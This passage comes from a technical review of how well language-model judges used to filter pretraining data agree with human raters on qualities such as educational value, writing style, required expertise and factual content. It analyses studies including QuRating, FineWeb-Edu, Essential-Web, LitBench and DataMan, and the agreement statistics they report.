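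Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. When the judges scored the answers, 85% to 93% of these pairs tied. When they compared the answers directly, they could declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time, and they tended to favour the answer with the more appealing tone. Rarely declaring ties also helped GPT-5 in Landesberg's test. This recovers information when one text is better, but when neither is, the judge chooses on the basis of something irrelevant.

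Two random web pages usually differ a lot, which gives comparison an advantage. QuRating also removes pairs on which the judge's choices are inconsistent. However, if a confident tone leads the judge to choose the wrong text every time, the pair stays in the training set because its margin is wide.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that comparison agrees better with people than scoring does, and that text designed to deceive a judge fools it more easily when it scores one answer at a time. Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both methods by having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them. This reduced the bias on a benchmark full of misleading answers and did better than scoring alone on an ordinary benchmark.

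However, whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the criterion. The judges in Tripathi's main experiments were supposed to assess how well an answer followed instructions or served the user, and tone should not have affected their assessment of instruction following. Under QuRating's prompt for writing style, a more assured tone might legitimately count as polish. The "elaborate" rewrites used dense sentences and technical vocabulary, which increase the expertise a reader needs, so a different choice would be correct when the criterion is required expertise. The warning applies most directly to facts and trivia, because the rewrites were not supposed to add any facts.

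## Web pages rated by both people and models

Wettig and colleagues picked texts for QuRating whose order seemed obvious. Most web pages have no obvious order, so researchers compare models' ratings of them with people's. Ali and colleagues did this for educational value, as the first step in building a multilingual filter. Essential AI did it for four properties, including reasoning depth and education level, and published the results in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025).

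### A human score for 511 pages

Ali and colleagues selected 511 English pages that Llama 3 had scored for FineWeb-Edu, drawing 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and taking all 11 with a 5. Fifteen people then scored the pages on the same scale, with three people rating each page independently. Each page's final human score was the one that at least two of them gave, or the average if all three differed.

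The raters were colleagues from the team's lab, and some co-wrote the paper. Most had degrees in computer science or a related field. Teachers would have been a more natural choice, since the scale measures how well a page would serve a primary or grade school.

The human raters received the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their instructions. In a pilot study without training, some people partly misunderstood the task despite having the prompt, so the team held a training session before the main study. A model judge gets only the written prompt.

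At least two of the three people gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages, and the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.56 points. The highest and lowest scores differed by at most one point on just over 60% of the pages and by at most two on 86%. Ali and colleagues consider this agreement high.

Chance alone could account for much of the 78.5%. If the three people had drawn their scores at random, in the proportions of the final human scores, at least two would have matched on about 62% of the pages. A two-point gap is also large on this scale, separating a superficial page that touches on education from one that could serve as a textbook chapter.

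The people were much stricter than Llama 3:

| Score | Pages with this score from Llama 3 | Pages with this final human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 186 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 |

Llama 3 gave 211 of these pages a 3 or more, which is the cut-off for FineWeb-Edu. People gave 119 pages a score that high, so they would have rejected at least 92 of Llama 3's 211, or 44%. The share they would reject in FineWeb-Edu itself may be different, because the team sampled as many 4s as 3s.

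### Rank correlations with the human scores

Ali and colleagues then tested 12 open-weight models as judges. Because they wanted a filter for many languages, they had the software DeepL and GPT-4o translate the pages into 35 European languages, and they kept the human scores from the English originals. Each judge received the FineWeb-Edu prompt in English and scored every page three times. The team combined the three scores in the same way as the human ones. These are the Spearman correlations with the human scores, averaged over the 35 languages:

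| Judge | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.699 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.682 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.645 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.640 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.626 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.617 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.462 |

The differences among the highest correlations mean little, because with 511 pages, a correlation of about 0.7 has a margin of error of 0.04 or 0.05. Averaging over 35 languages barely reduces this margin, since the pages and human scores are the same for every language.

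The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, failed to produce a valid score in three attempts on half of the pages. This share ranged from 28% in Czech to 65% in Norwegian, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 in Irish to 0.62 in Portuguese. Llama-3.1-8B failed on about 8% of the pages, and the other ten models on less than half a percent. Ali and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum size to judge pages. Above that size, larger models were not reliably better, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

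People read the English pages while the judges read translations, so translation errors could have lowered the correlations. Native speakers checked 42 pages in each of six languages and found at most slight errors in 88% to 98% of them, depending on the language. The team also published tables comparing three of the best judges' scores on the English originals with the human scores. Correlations calculated from these rounded figures are about 0.70 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.68 for Mistral-3.1-24B. These are almost the same as on the translations, so a correlation of about 0.7 seems to hold for English too.

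It probably overstates how well these judges would rank a random sample of the web, because the team chose pages evenly across most of Llama 3's rating scale.

A correlation of 0.7 also allows many errors when pages are selected by a cut-off score. On the English pages, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same score as people about 37% of the time. A cut-off of 3 on its scores would have kept about 100 of the 119 pages that people scored 3 or more, along with about 97 of the 392 that they scored lower. Nearly half of the pages kept would therefore have had human scores below 3. Gemma-3-27B had the highest average correlation but tended to score about a point too high, and the same cut-off would have kept about half of the 392.

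The team then trained distilled raters on the scores of the three judges, and these small models matched people slightly better than the judges had. The rater trained on Mistral's scores reached an average correlation of 0.745, compared with 0.680 for Mistral itself. Ali and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the rater's decimal scores and part to the quality of its embedding model. Another likely reason is that some of a judge's errors are random. A small model trained on 500,000 pages can't reproduce those errors, so it learns mostly the consistent patterns in the judge's scores.

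### People who agreed more with models than with one another

Every document in Essential AI's corpus has labels for 12 categories. To check whether models could serve as the reference for these labels, the company had six people label 1,150 documents in four of the categories: subject matter, type of document, reasoning depth and education level. Persons A, B and C labelled half of the documents, and D, E and F labelled the rest. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, also labelled the documents. The table shows Cohen's kappa, averaged over the four categories.

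| Person | With the other two people | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.42, 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Each person agreed more with either model than with either other person. The two models agreed with each other even more, at 0.81. Essential AI took this as support for using models rather than people as the reference.

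The result has at least three possible explanations. The models' ratings may be close to a consensus that each person departs from in a different way. The people may have been careless or poorly prepared. Or the models may share conventions that people do not follow, in which case their agreement with each other would be weak evidence that their ratings are right.

To weigh these explanations, suppose that each document has one label that raters tend towards. A rater recognises this label with probability *p* and otherwise guesses each label in proportion to how common it is. Two raters then agree beyond chance only if both recognise the label, so their kappa is the product of their values of *p*.

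- The average kappa between two people was 0.46, so *p* for a typical person is the square root of 0.46, or 0.68.
- The average between a person and a model was 0.64, so *p* for a model is 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94.
- The two models should therefore have a kappa of about 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.89 with each other.

If the models shared conventions of their own, they would agree with each other more than this calculation predicts. They agreed less, at 0.81, so the averages show no sign of such conventions, although they could still exist in one of the four categories. The calculation cannot detect habits that people and models share. For example, if both treat jargon as a sign of difficulty, the calculation counts their shared mistakes as correct labels.

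The figures are consistent with people and models trying to give roughly the same labels, and people succeeding less often. Within each group of three, ranking people by their agreement with the other people gives the same order as ranking them by their agreement with the models. Poor preparation may partly explain why people succeed less often. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* mentions no training for its six people, and in Ali's pilot untrained people misread the instructions for a single criterion. But a person who consistently holds an unusual view of what counts as advanced reasoning would also have a low *p*, so the calculation does not show that the differences between people are mistakes.

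The scoring rule may have helped the models too. Raters could give a document two labels in a category, and two raters counted as agreeing if they shared at least one label. If a page is both a tutorial and a list of frequently asked questions, two people who each choose a different one of those labels disagree, but a model that gives both labels agrees with each of them. The correction for chance accounts for how often each rater gives two labels, but it treats the second label as random, and a sensible second label is much more likely to match than a random one. If the models gave second labels more often than people did, some of their advantage comes from this rule.

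The averages also combine very different tasks. Subject matter and document type are mostly matters of fact, while reasoning depth and education level are closer to required expertise. Agreement on the last two could be higher or lower than the average.

### Texts that divide people and models alike

Two studies of other kinds of text help explain why people disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated the labelling for 14 published studies in political science. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, for 100 texts. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled all the texts without training or discussion. Thirteen models labelled the same texts from the same written instructions.

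On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha between them averaged 0.61. Each of the 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an average alpha with the students of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the average alpha fell to 0.28 among the students and to 0.29–0.44 for the same 12 models with the students. On these harder tasks, the models agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed with one another, much as in Essential AI's results.

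People and models also largely found the same texts hard to agree on. On the first group of tasks, when two students agreed about a text, the models matched the third student 89% of the time on average. When the two disagreed, this fell to 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that had divided the students, as did 165 paid online workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. These workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

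Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and instructions causes much of the disagreement, and that a model's label is not necessarily wrong when it differs from a human's. Another possible explanation is that some texts are hard to rate, so people and models make more mistakes on them even when there is one right answer.

To test their explanation, they rewrote the instructions for a task on which the students' alpha was 0.27, with sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose to 0.64, and several models' alpha with the students reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

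This suggests that vague instructions caused much of the disagreement on that task. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the students wrote the new rules themselves and relabelled the same texts. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped draft the original instructions for all 14 tasks, which could have favoured the models. The main findings still held on three studies for which the team used the original, more detailed instructions.

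*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) studied evaluative language in transcripts of TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students spent a semester learning to label sentences as evaluative or not, and to sort the evaluative ones by whether they express a feeling, judge a person's conduct or assess a thing. A senior linguist labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference, and three models did the same task. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

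| Raters | Evaluative or not | Feeling | Conduct | Assessment of a thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models matched the senior linguist better than the students did on all three kinds of evaluation, but no figure in the table reaches 0.5. The students often disagreed despite a semester of training, and the team attributes many of these disagreements to the guidelines, which did not say whether to label only what a sentence states or also what it implies. For instance, two raters read "We have knowledge" as praise and a third read it as a plain fact. The raters also differed in their command of English,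 and none was a native speaker.

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the machine labels are reliable enough to train a classifier. They also doubt that every sentence has a single correct label. When they trained Qwen on 60% of the senior linguist's labels, it became better at spotting evaluative sentences but worse at sorting them.

This conclusion may be too pessimistic for distilled raters, which usually learn from hundreds of thousands of ratings instead of a few hundred. With that many ratings, random errors largely cancel, as the results from Ali's distilled raters suggest, but errors that recur on the same kind of text remain.

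### How far human disagreement limits measured agreement

When people disagree, even an ideal judge cannot match their labels perfectly, but it can agree with one person more than two people agree with each other. Researchers sometimes underestimate the limit for a judge by setting it at the agreement between people. In the calculation for Essential AI's documents, a typical person recognised the common label with a probability of 0.68. A judge that always recognised it would have a kappa of 1 × 0.68 = 0.68 with that person, while two people have a kappa of 0.46 with each other. Under these assumptions, the limit for agreement with one person is the square root of the agreement between two people.

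By this standard, the two models in Essential AI's test were close to the limit, with average kappas of 0.62 and 0.66. The models in Nakamura's study were further from it. They reached at most 0.64 on the first seven tasks, where the limit is about 0.78, and at most 0.44 on the others, where it is about 0.53. Human disagreement therefore does not explain all of the differences between the models' labels and the human labels.

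Combining several people's ratings raises the limit, because their individual errors partly cancel. Ali and colleagues did not publish a limit for their 511 pages, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

1. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores imply a variance of about 0.8 among people rating the same page.
2. Averaging three ratings divides this by three, to about 0.27.
3. The final human scores have a variance of 1.56 across the 511 pages, so individual differences account for about 17% of it.
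4. A judge that perfectly matched what the raters had in common would have a correlation of about √0.83, or 0.91, with the final scores.

The estimate treats all the final scores as averages, although most were majority votes, but it still suggests that the best judges, at about 0.7, were well below the limit. The distilled rater supports this. It reached 0.745 on the same scores, so human disagreement cannot have kept the judges at 0.7.

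By a rough estimate from the same figures, a fourth trained rater from the same group would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with the final scores. The best judges thus ordered the pages about as well as that rater would have, although an ideal judge could have done much better.

These limits depend on the instructions as well as the criterion. In Nakamura's rewritten task, the limit for agreement with one student rose from about 0.52 to 0.80, although the texts stayed the same. A low limit may therefore mean that the criterion needs a better definition. But a clearer rule can also raise agreement while making the ratings less valid, as it would if the instructions for writing style said to count spelling mistakes.

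Human labels are no use for telling a good judge from a bad one when the people who made them barely agree. Recognising emotive rhetoric was probably the closest of Nakamura's 14 tasks to writing style. The three students agreed on 53% of the labels on average, and their alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Any judge tested against one of those students would probably have scored close to zero, however well it recognised emotive language.

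## Human evidence on writing style, required expertise and factual content

The people in Ali's study scored educational value, and the labels from Essential AI's raters included education level and reasoning depth. Neither team asked people about writing style or about facts and trivia, and education level only approximates required expertise. In 2024, Wettig and colleagues called for collecting human quality judgements on a large scale to test how robust the models' ratings are and to show how subjective each criterion is.

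Later projects that took up these criteria have tended to use a stronger model as the reference instead. *FIRE* (2025), a method for combining several quality ratings, turned QuRating's four questions into yes-or-no questions about single texts and had GPT-4o answer them to check the selected data. Zhuang and colleagues chose their judge by its agreement with GPT-4 on 1,000 texts. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a rater for writing, knowledge and other qualities on GPT-4o's scores for 500,000 web documents. None of these three projects took its reference from human judgements on the scale that Wettig and colleagues had in mind, if such judgements exist.

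The closest human evidence comes from related tasks, such as choosing between short stories, rating the fluency of summaries and grading the difficulty of reading material.

### Stories that readers preferred

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, tested whether models prefer the same stories as readers do. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where people post short fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as the better one. Votes also reflect things other than quality, so the team filtered the pairs:

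- Both stories had at least 10 votes, and their totals differed by at least 25%.
- The winner was always the later of the two, so it had not won merely by being online longer.
- In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was the longer story. The team removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer.

This left 2,480 test pairs of stories averaging 550 words. Ten off-the-shelf models judged each pair in both orders, giving an explanation before each verdict.

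| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the best result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

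The team also trained models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The best of these, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Noise in the votes therefore cannot explain why Claude reached only 73%, since a much smaller model did better on the same pairs. The training set was less than a fifth the size of the set GPT-3.5-turbo judged for each QuRating criterion. A set of human judgments as small as this one might be enough to train a rater for writing style directly, without a language model to label the pairs.

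Such a rater would learn the taste of whoever supplied the judgements. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing stories were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories. These qualities differ somewhat from "polished and beautiful", the wording of the QuRating prompt. Some of the judges may not have been assessing the writing at all. The team tried several prompts for each family of models and kept the most accurate, and three of the candidate prompts were instructions to predict Reddit votes.

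The trained model also generalised poorly to other texts. On five public benchmarks of writing quality, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text, its accuracy was 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained model ranked the stories for each prompt. Paid readers preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one only 56.4% of the time. This result supports the model only weakly, though Fein and colleagues present it as evidence in the model's favour.

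Judging these stories is in some ways harder than judging web pages, because both stories in a pair answer the same prompt and have found some readers, whereas two random web pages may be an essay and a list of spare parts. On ordinary pairs, a good judge would probably score between Claude's 73% on stories and GPT-3.5-turbo's 97.6% on hand-picked texts. But the web is mostly non-fiction, and a judge that recognises a satisfying plot may not be able to tell which of two product manuals is better written.

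### Fluency and perplexity

A cruder measure of good prose needs no prompt at all. Perplexity is a number that expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. If *m* is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens, then

perplexity = *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>

Predictable text has a low perplexity. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

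Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared perplexity with prompting on eight data sets that people had rated. These contained news summaries, conversations, stories and answers to questions, mostly written by models. The team tried three prompts: one asked for a general quality score, one named the criterion, and one also described each point on the scale. For criteria that concern the text itself, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, against 0.44 for prompting. The results for four of these criteria were very uneven:

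| Criterion | Perplexity | General prompt | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Perplexity did better on fluency, which in this study mainly meant grammar, spelling and sentence structure, and worse on whether a text sounded natural. The average of 0.51 also includes harmlessness, which has nothing to do with style and had a correlation of 1.00. Across all criteria, the best model's perplexity reached 0.33, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4-Turbo with a full description. The team could not compute perplexity for OpenAI's models, so GPT-4-Turbo might have scored higher if its perplexity had been available.

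The fluency row raises a separate concern, because the judges' scores matched human ratings of fluency equally well whether or not the prompt mentioned fluency. The scores may reflect a general impression of quality rather than fluency specifically.

QuRating's style ratings are also related to perplexity. Wettig and colleagues compared their distilled rater's output with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to a million sequences of text. The rank correlation for writing style was 0.50, so more predictable texts tended to get higher ratings. Style ratings for web text should not follow predictability too closely, because much predictable web text is not well written. In examples from the DataMan project, a list of monthly rainfall figures has a perplexity of 1.19 and a modernist poem has one of 72. Low perplexity was a safer sign of quality in Murugadoss's study, where the summaries and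 answers were nearly all ordinary prose.

Evidence about fluency is most relevant to projects that define style narrowly. In the CuraWeb project, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate writing from 0 to 3 on spelling, grammar, punctuation and overall quality, with the highest score for text without errors. Cui and colleagues also count "engagement", meaning that the text holds a reader's interest through varied sentences and a suitable tone. The votes on stories may be more informative about engagement. Neither the fluency evidence nor the votes correspond to QuRating's "beautiful". QuRating warns that its ratings do not measure literary value and should not be used to study texts for their own sake.

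### What a reader needs to know

Required expertise depends on the reader, as beauty does, although it sounds more objective. According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), how easily someone can read a text depends on its vocabulary, its sentence structure, how well its parts connect and the reader's background knowledge. Required expertise is mostly about the last of these. A child knows every word in "Every field is a ring", but only someone who has studied abstract algebra can understand the sentence.

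Readability studies are still the nearest large body of human ratings, because people have already assigned levels to their texts. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* tested open-weight models in several languages and found that they estimated readability substantially better when they reasoned before answering. But the trained story judges' agreement with readers fell from 78% to 72% when they wrote out their reasons first. This may be because a judge can work out step by step whether a text presupposes calculus, but may have no such steps for deciding which story is more enjoyable. QuRating's judge answered with a single letter, so it may have rated required expertise less accurately than it could have.

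Instructions written for human raters also help, as do examples. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) gave a language model the same instructions that people in an earlier study had used to sort texts into three levels. Adding five worked examples brought the model's ratings closer to the human ones. Sorting texts into three levels is a much coarser task than ranking billions of web pages, but it may be enough for a developer who only wants to separate elementary from advanced material.

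*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on whether a model that understands nearly everything can judge what other readers find difficult. Human experts struggle with this when they forget what beginners do not know. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o outperformed human participants on several parts of a reading comprehension test. When asked to estimate how difficult the questions were, both models could tell difficulty levels apart, but o1's estimates covered a narrower range.

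A narrow range of scores does not necessarily make the ranking worse, so it matters mainly to developers who apply a fixed cut-off. But if the judge gives whole-number scores, some small differences become ties.

A model can also judge how difficult a text is for people even if the model itself has no difficulty with it. Its training data includes textbooks, course outlines and questions from confused students, and it can infer from these what people usually learn first. QuRating's results are consistent with this. Its ratings for required expertise had a correlation of −0.02 with Llama 2's probabilities, so they did not simply measure how hard the text was for a model to predict. This does not show that the ratings match what people find hard, since a model can predict a sentence well even when people find it hard to understand.

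The greater risk may be that the judge rates the subject or the genre instead of the text. Zhuang and colleagues' scale for professionalism, their version of required expertise, encourages this by describing its levels through examples, such as nursery rhymes and children's books for the first point, popular science for the second, and academic papers and advanced textbooks for the fourth. The prompt instructs the judge to disregard style, grammar and spelling, but also to consider the content's accuracy, which has little to do with how much a reader must know. Readability tests with texts on one subject at several levels would show whether a judge relies on such cues.

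### Counting facts, judging their obscurity and checking their truth

QuRating's prompt for facts and trivia requires the judge to consider both how many facts a text contains and how obscure they are, but it has no rule for weighing one against the other. If a school book about the planets contains twenty well-known facts and a village guide contains eight obscure ones about its church bells, two people who understand the prompt perfectly could choose differently. The prompt also leaves out whether the facts are true.

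Counting facts seems the most promising of these tasks for human raters, but they would first need to know what counts as one fact and whether to count facts or measure their density. "She was born in Oslo in 1903" could be one fact or two. Under the QuRating prompt, the judge must favour the text with "more" facts but ignore length. A 500-word text with twelve facts has more facts than a 250-word text with eight, but it is less dense. Wettig and colleagues describe their aim as finding texts with a high density of rarely mentioned facts, which suggests that raters should measure density, but a judge receives only the prompt.

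A judge might also give a page a higher score for knowledge because it is well written. In the CuraWeb corpus, writing scores correlated at 0.52 with knowledge scores, even though the writing scale is about spelling, grammar and punctuation. Li and colleagues consider the correlations among their scores low. The correlation may also be real, because careful publishers may produce pages that are both correct in language and rich in content. Human ratings of the same pages could settle this. If people's scores for the two qualities were much less correlated, one of the judge's scores would probably be influencing the other.

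How obscure a document's facts are is harder to rate than how many facts it contains, for both people and models. A cricket statistic may be common knowledge in Mumbai but unheard of in Oslo, so ratings from a small group of similar people would mostly reflect what they happen to know. Asking many people whether they already knew each fact could help avoid this. Models have a similar difficulty, since their training data may include thousands of pages about something few people have heard of.

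The closest human evidence on truth comes from Murugadoss's study, where people had rated the logical correctness of answers to reasoning and programming tasks. GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 gave low scores to wrong answers, while the other models rated most of them very good. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve a task itself before it can grade someone else's solution. By the same reasoning, a judge can confirm a fact only if it knows the fact or can look it up. Today's models know far more than those of 2024, but the facts that rate highest on QuRating's criterion are also the ones a judge is least likely to know.

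This makes it risky to include truth in the criterion without giving the judge a way to check it. Cui and colleagues, whose score for facts also covers accuracy, ask for many "non-trivial, verifiable facts". A judge can tell from the wording whether a claim is verifiable. If it cannot tell whether the claim is true, it may judge by how confident or scholarly the page sounds.

### What DataMan's agreement figure measures

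DataMan, a 2025 rating scheme, divides quality into 14 criteria. Several of these, including professionalism, creativity, knowledge novelty and style consistency, are close to QuRating's. GPT-4-Turbo scored documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the team trained a distilled rater on about 357,000 of the scored documents.

The project advertises 95% agreement with human experts. The test behind this figure appears to resemble QuRating's test on 1,600 hand-picked pairs, but with fewer documents. For every criterion except the overall score, the team collected documents that an independent panel had already rated, and chose ten with high ratings and ten with low ratings so that the difference would be clear. For professionalism, the high set came from technical reports, industry white papers and legal documents, and the low set from personal blogs, tweets and children's literature. For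 creativity, the high set came from poetry and creative writing, and the low set from technical documents and routine business letters. For knowledge novelty, the high set came from new research papers and expert interviews, and the low set from common tutorials and outdated news.

As with QuRating's test, a judge could do well on all three by recognising genres. With 20 documents, each misplaced document changes the result by five percentage points. The team also used the same documents to tune its prompts, which would tend to raise the agreement. Using a panel that did not write the prompts is an improvement on QuRating's test, but agreement on ordinary pages could still be much lower than the 95% on such texts.

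DataMan's figures for individual criteria on its main test set measure how often the distilled rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4-Turbo, not how often it agreed with human ratings. On about 8,600 documents, the scores matched 76.8% of the time for professionalism, 79.5% for creativity, 78.4% for knowledge novelty and 76.4% for style consistency.

The project also published scores for the ten texts that Wettig and colleagues had ranked by writing style. They appear here in that order, from best to worst.

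| Text | Style consistency | Professionalism | Knowledge novelty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald's novel | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| CRISPR abstract | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wikipedia on a coal shortage | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bellingcat report | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Review of *The Godfather* | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Restaurant review | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reddit post | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Child's story | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
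| Spam messages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Random characters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores for style consistency put 36 of the 45 pairs in the human order, tie on nine and reverse none. They agree with the human order as well as GPT-3.5-turbo's comparisons of the same texts do, and better than its scores do. However, style consistency is a different quality from beauty, and with 14 criteria, one might fit this well by chance.

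The other columns are less reassuring. The Reddit post, about a software engineer whose employer treats him badly as he nears retirement, demands no special knowledge. Yet it scores the same for professionalism as a detailed encyclopedia article, and higher than Fitzgerald, perhaps because it mentions engineering and patents. For knowledge novelty, the article on a forgotten coal shortage in Alberta scores no higher than a film review. A passage of fiction gets full marks for accuracy while a child's misspelt story gets 2, so the accuracy score seems to reflect correct language more than true statements.

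DataMan's larger data set suggests a similar problem with professionalism. GPT-4-Turbo gave documents on mathematics an average score of 4.86 out of 5. Because scores are whole numbers, at least 86% of these documents must have received a 5. Many were probably research papers, but a rating that gives nearly all mathematics the highest score can hardly separate an introductory page from an advanced one.

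### The criteria in order of human support

Of the three properties, required expertise has the strongest human evidence. Models agreed fairly well with people who rated real web pages for education level, though Essential AI published only the average agreement over four categories. Garrod's distilled rater also broadly matched the levels already marked on teaching materials. Schools and universities teach subjects in a roughly agreed order, so raters don't have to rely only on their own taste. The evidence is stronger for broad levels than for fine distinctions within a subject.

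Writing style comes second. It has far more human data, but the data come from readers of amateur fiction, and the best off-the-shelf judge agreed with those readers at a kappa of only 0.46. Judges probably detect clumsy or ungrammatical prose more reliably than they choose between two competent texts.

Facts and trivia ranks last for now because it had the lowest agreement on hand-picked texts and its prompt combines two questions that people could answer differently. Its rank is the least certain, because the number of facts in a passage is more objective than the passage's beauty. With a clear rule for counting facts, human raters might agree more closely on this than on style.

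## Agreement between one model and another

Human ratings of ordinary web pages are scarce, so developers more often check a judge against another language model, usually a larger and more expensive one. A strong model can label thousands of documents in a few hours, using the same prompt as the judge. The comparison is a good test of whether the cheaper model can replace the expensive one without changing the ratings much, but it can't show whether the expensive model's ratings are right, because the two models may share mistakes.

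Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models rate the same document at opposite ends of a scale, either one of them has misapplied the criterion or the criterion is too vague to determine the rating. A developer would want to know about either problem.

### Seven candidates compared with GPT-4

Zhuang and colleagues chose the judge for Meta-rater by comparing seven candidate models with GPT-4. The candidates were three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. All eight models scored the same 1,000 documents from Wikipedia, books, Reddit, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and Common Crawl for professionalism (their term for required expertise), readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Llama-3.3-70B's scores agreed most closely with GPT-4's on all four criteria, as measured by Kendall's tau.

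The paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B agreed most closely with GPT-4 but does not give the coefficients, so the agreement may have been strong or only better than the other candidates'. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several candidates are newer. Wherever a candidate avoided a mistake that GPT-4 had made, its tau would have fallen. The wide mix of sources probably raised every candidate's tau.

Reassuringly, a model from Meta agreed with GPT-4 more closely than GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo did, even though those two come from the same company as GPT-4 and might share its rating tendencies.

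Llama-3.3-70B then scored a much larger sample, and the team used its scores to train a rater for each criterion. On 93,428 held-out documents, the raters' accuracy against Llama's scores was between 92% and 96%, with F1 scores from 87% to 92%. These figures support the claim that the professionalism rater measures required expertise only if the rater scores documents as Llama does, Llama scores them as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 judges expertise as people do. Zhuang and colleagues tested only the first two assumptions.

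### Gemini 3 Pro as the reference

Idahl and colleagues used a more recent reference for propella-1, their family of small models that label 18 properties of a document. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 3,000 test documents, and the team compared the labels on every property except a one-sentence summary. The remaining 17 properties called for three measures of agreement:

- Eleven properties have ordered levels, so the team used quadratic weighted kappa. They include content quality, which covers writing and presentation, and audience level, which is close to required expertise. Another is information density, the share of a text that is not repetition or padding.
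- Five properties, such as content type, can take several labels at once. Here the team divided the number of labels that both models gave by the number that at least one of them gave. If one model calls a page "instructional" and "reference" and the other calls it only "instructional", the result is 1/2.
- For the presence of personal information, a yes-or-no question, the team used F1.

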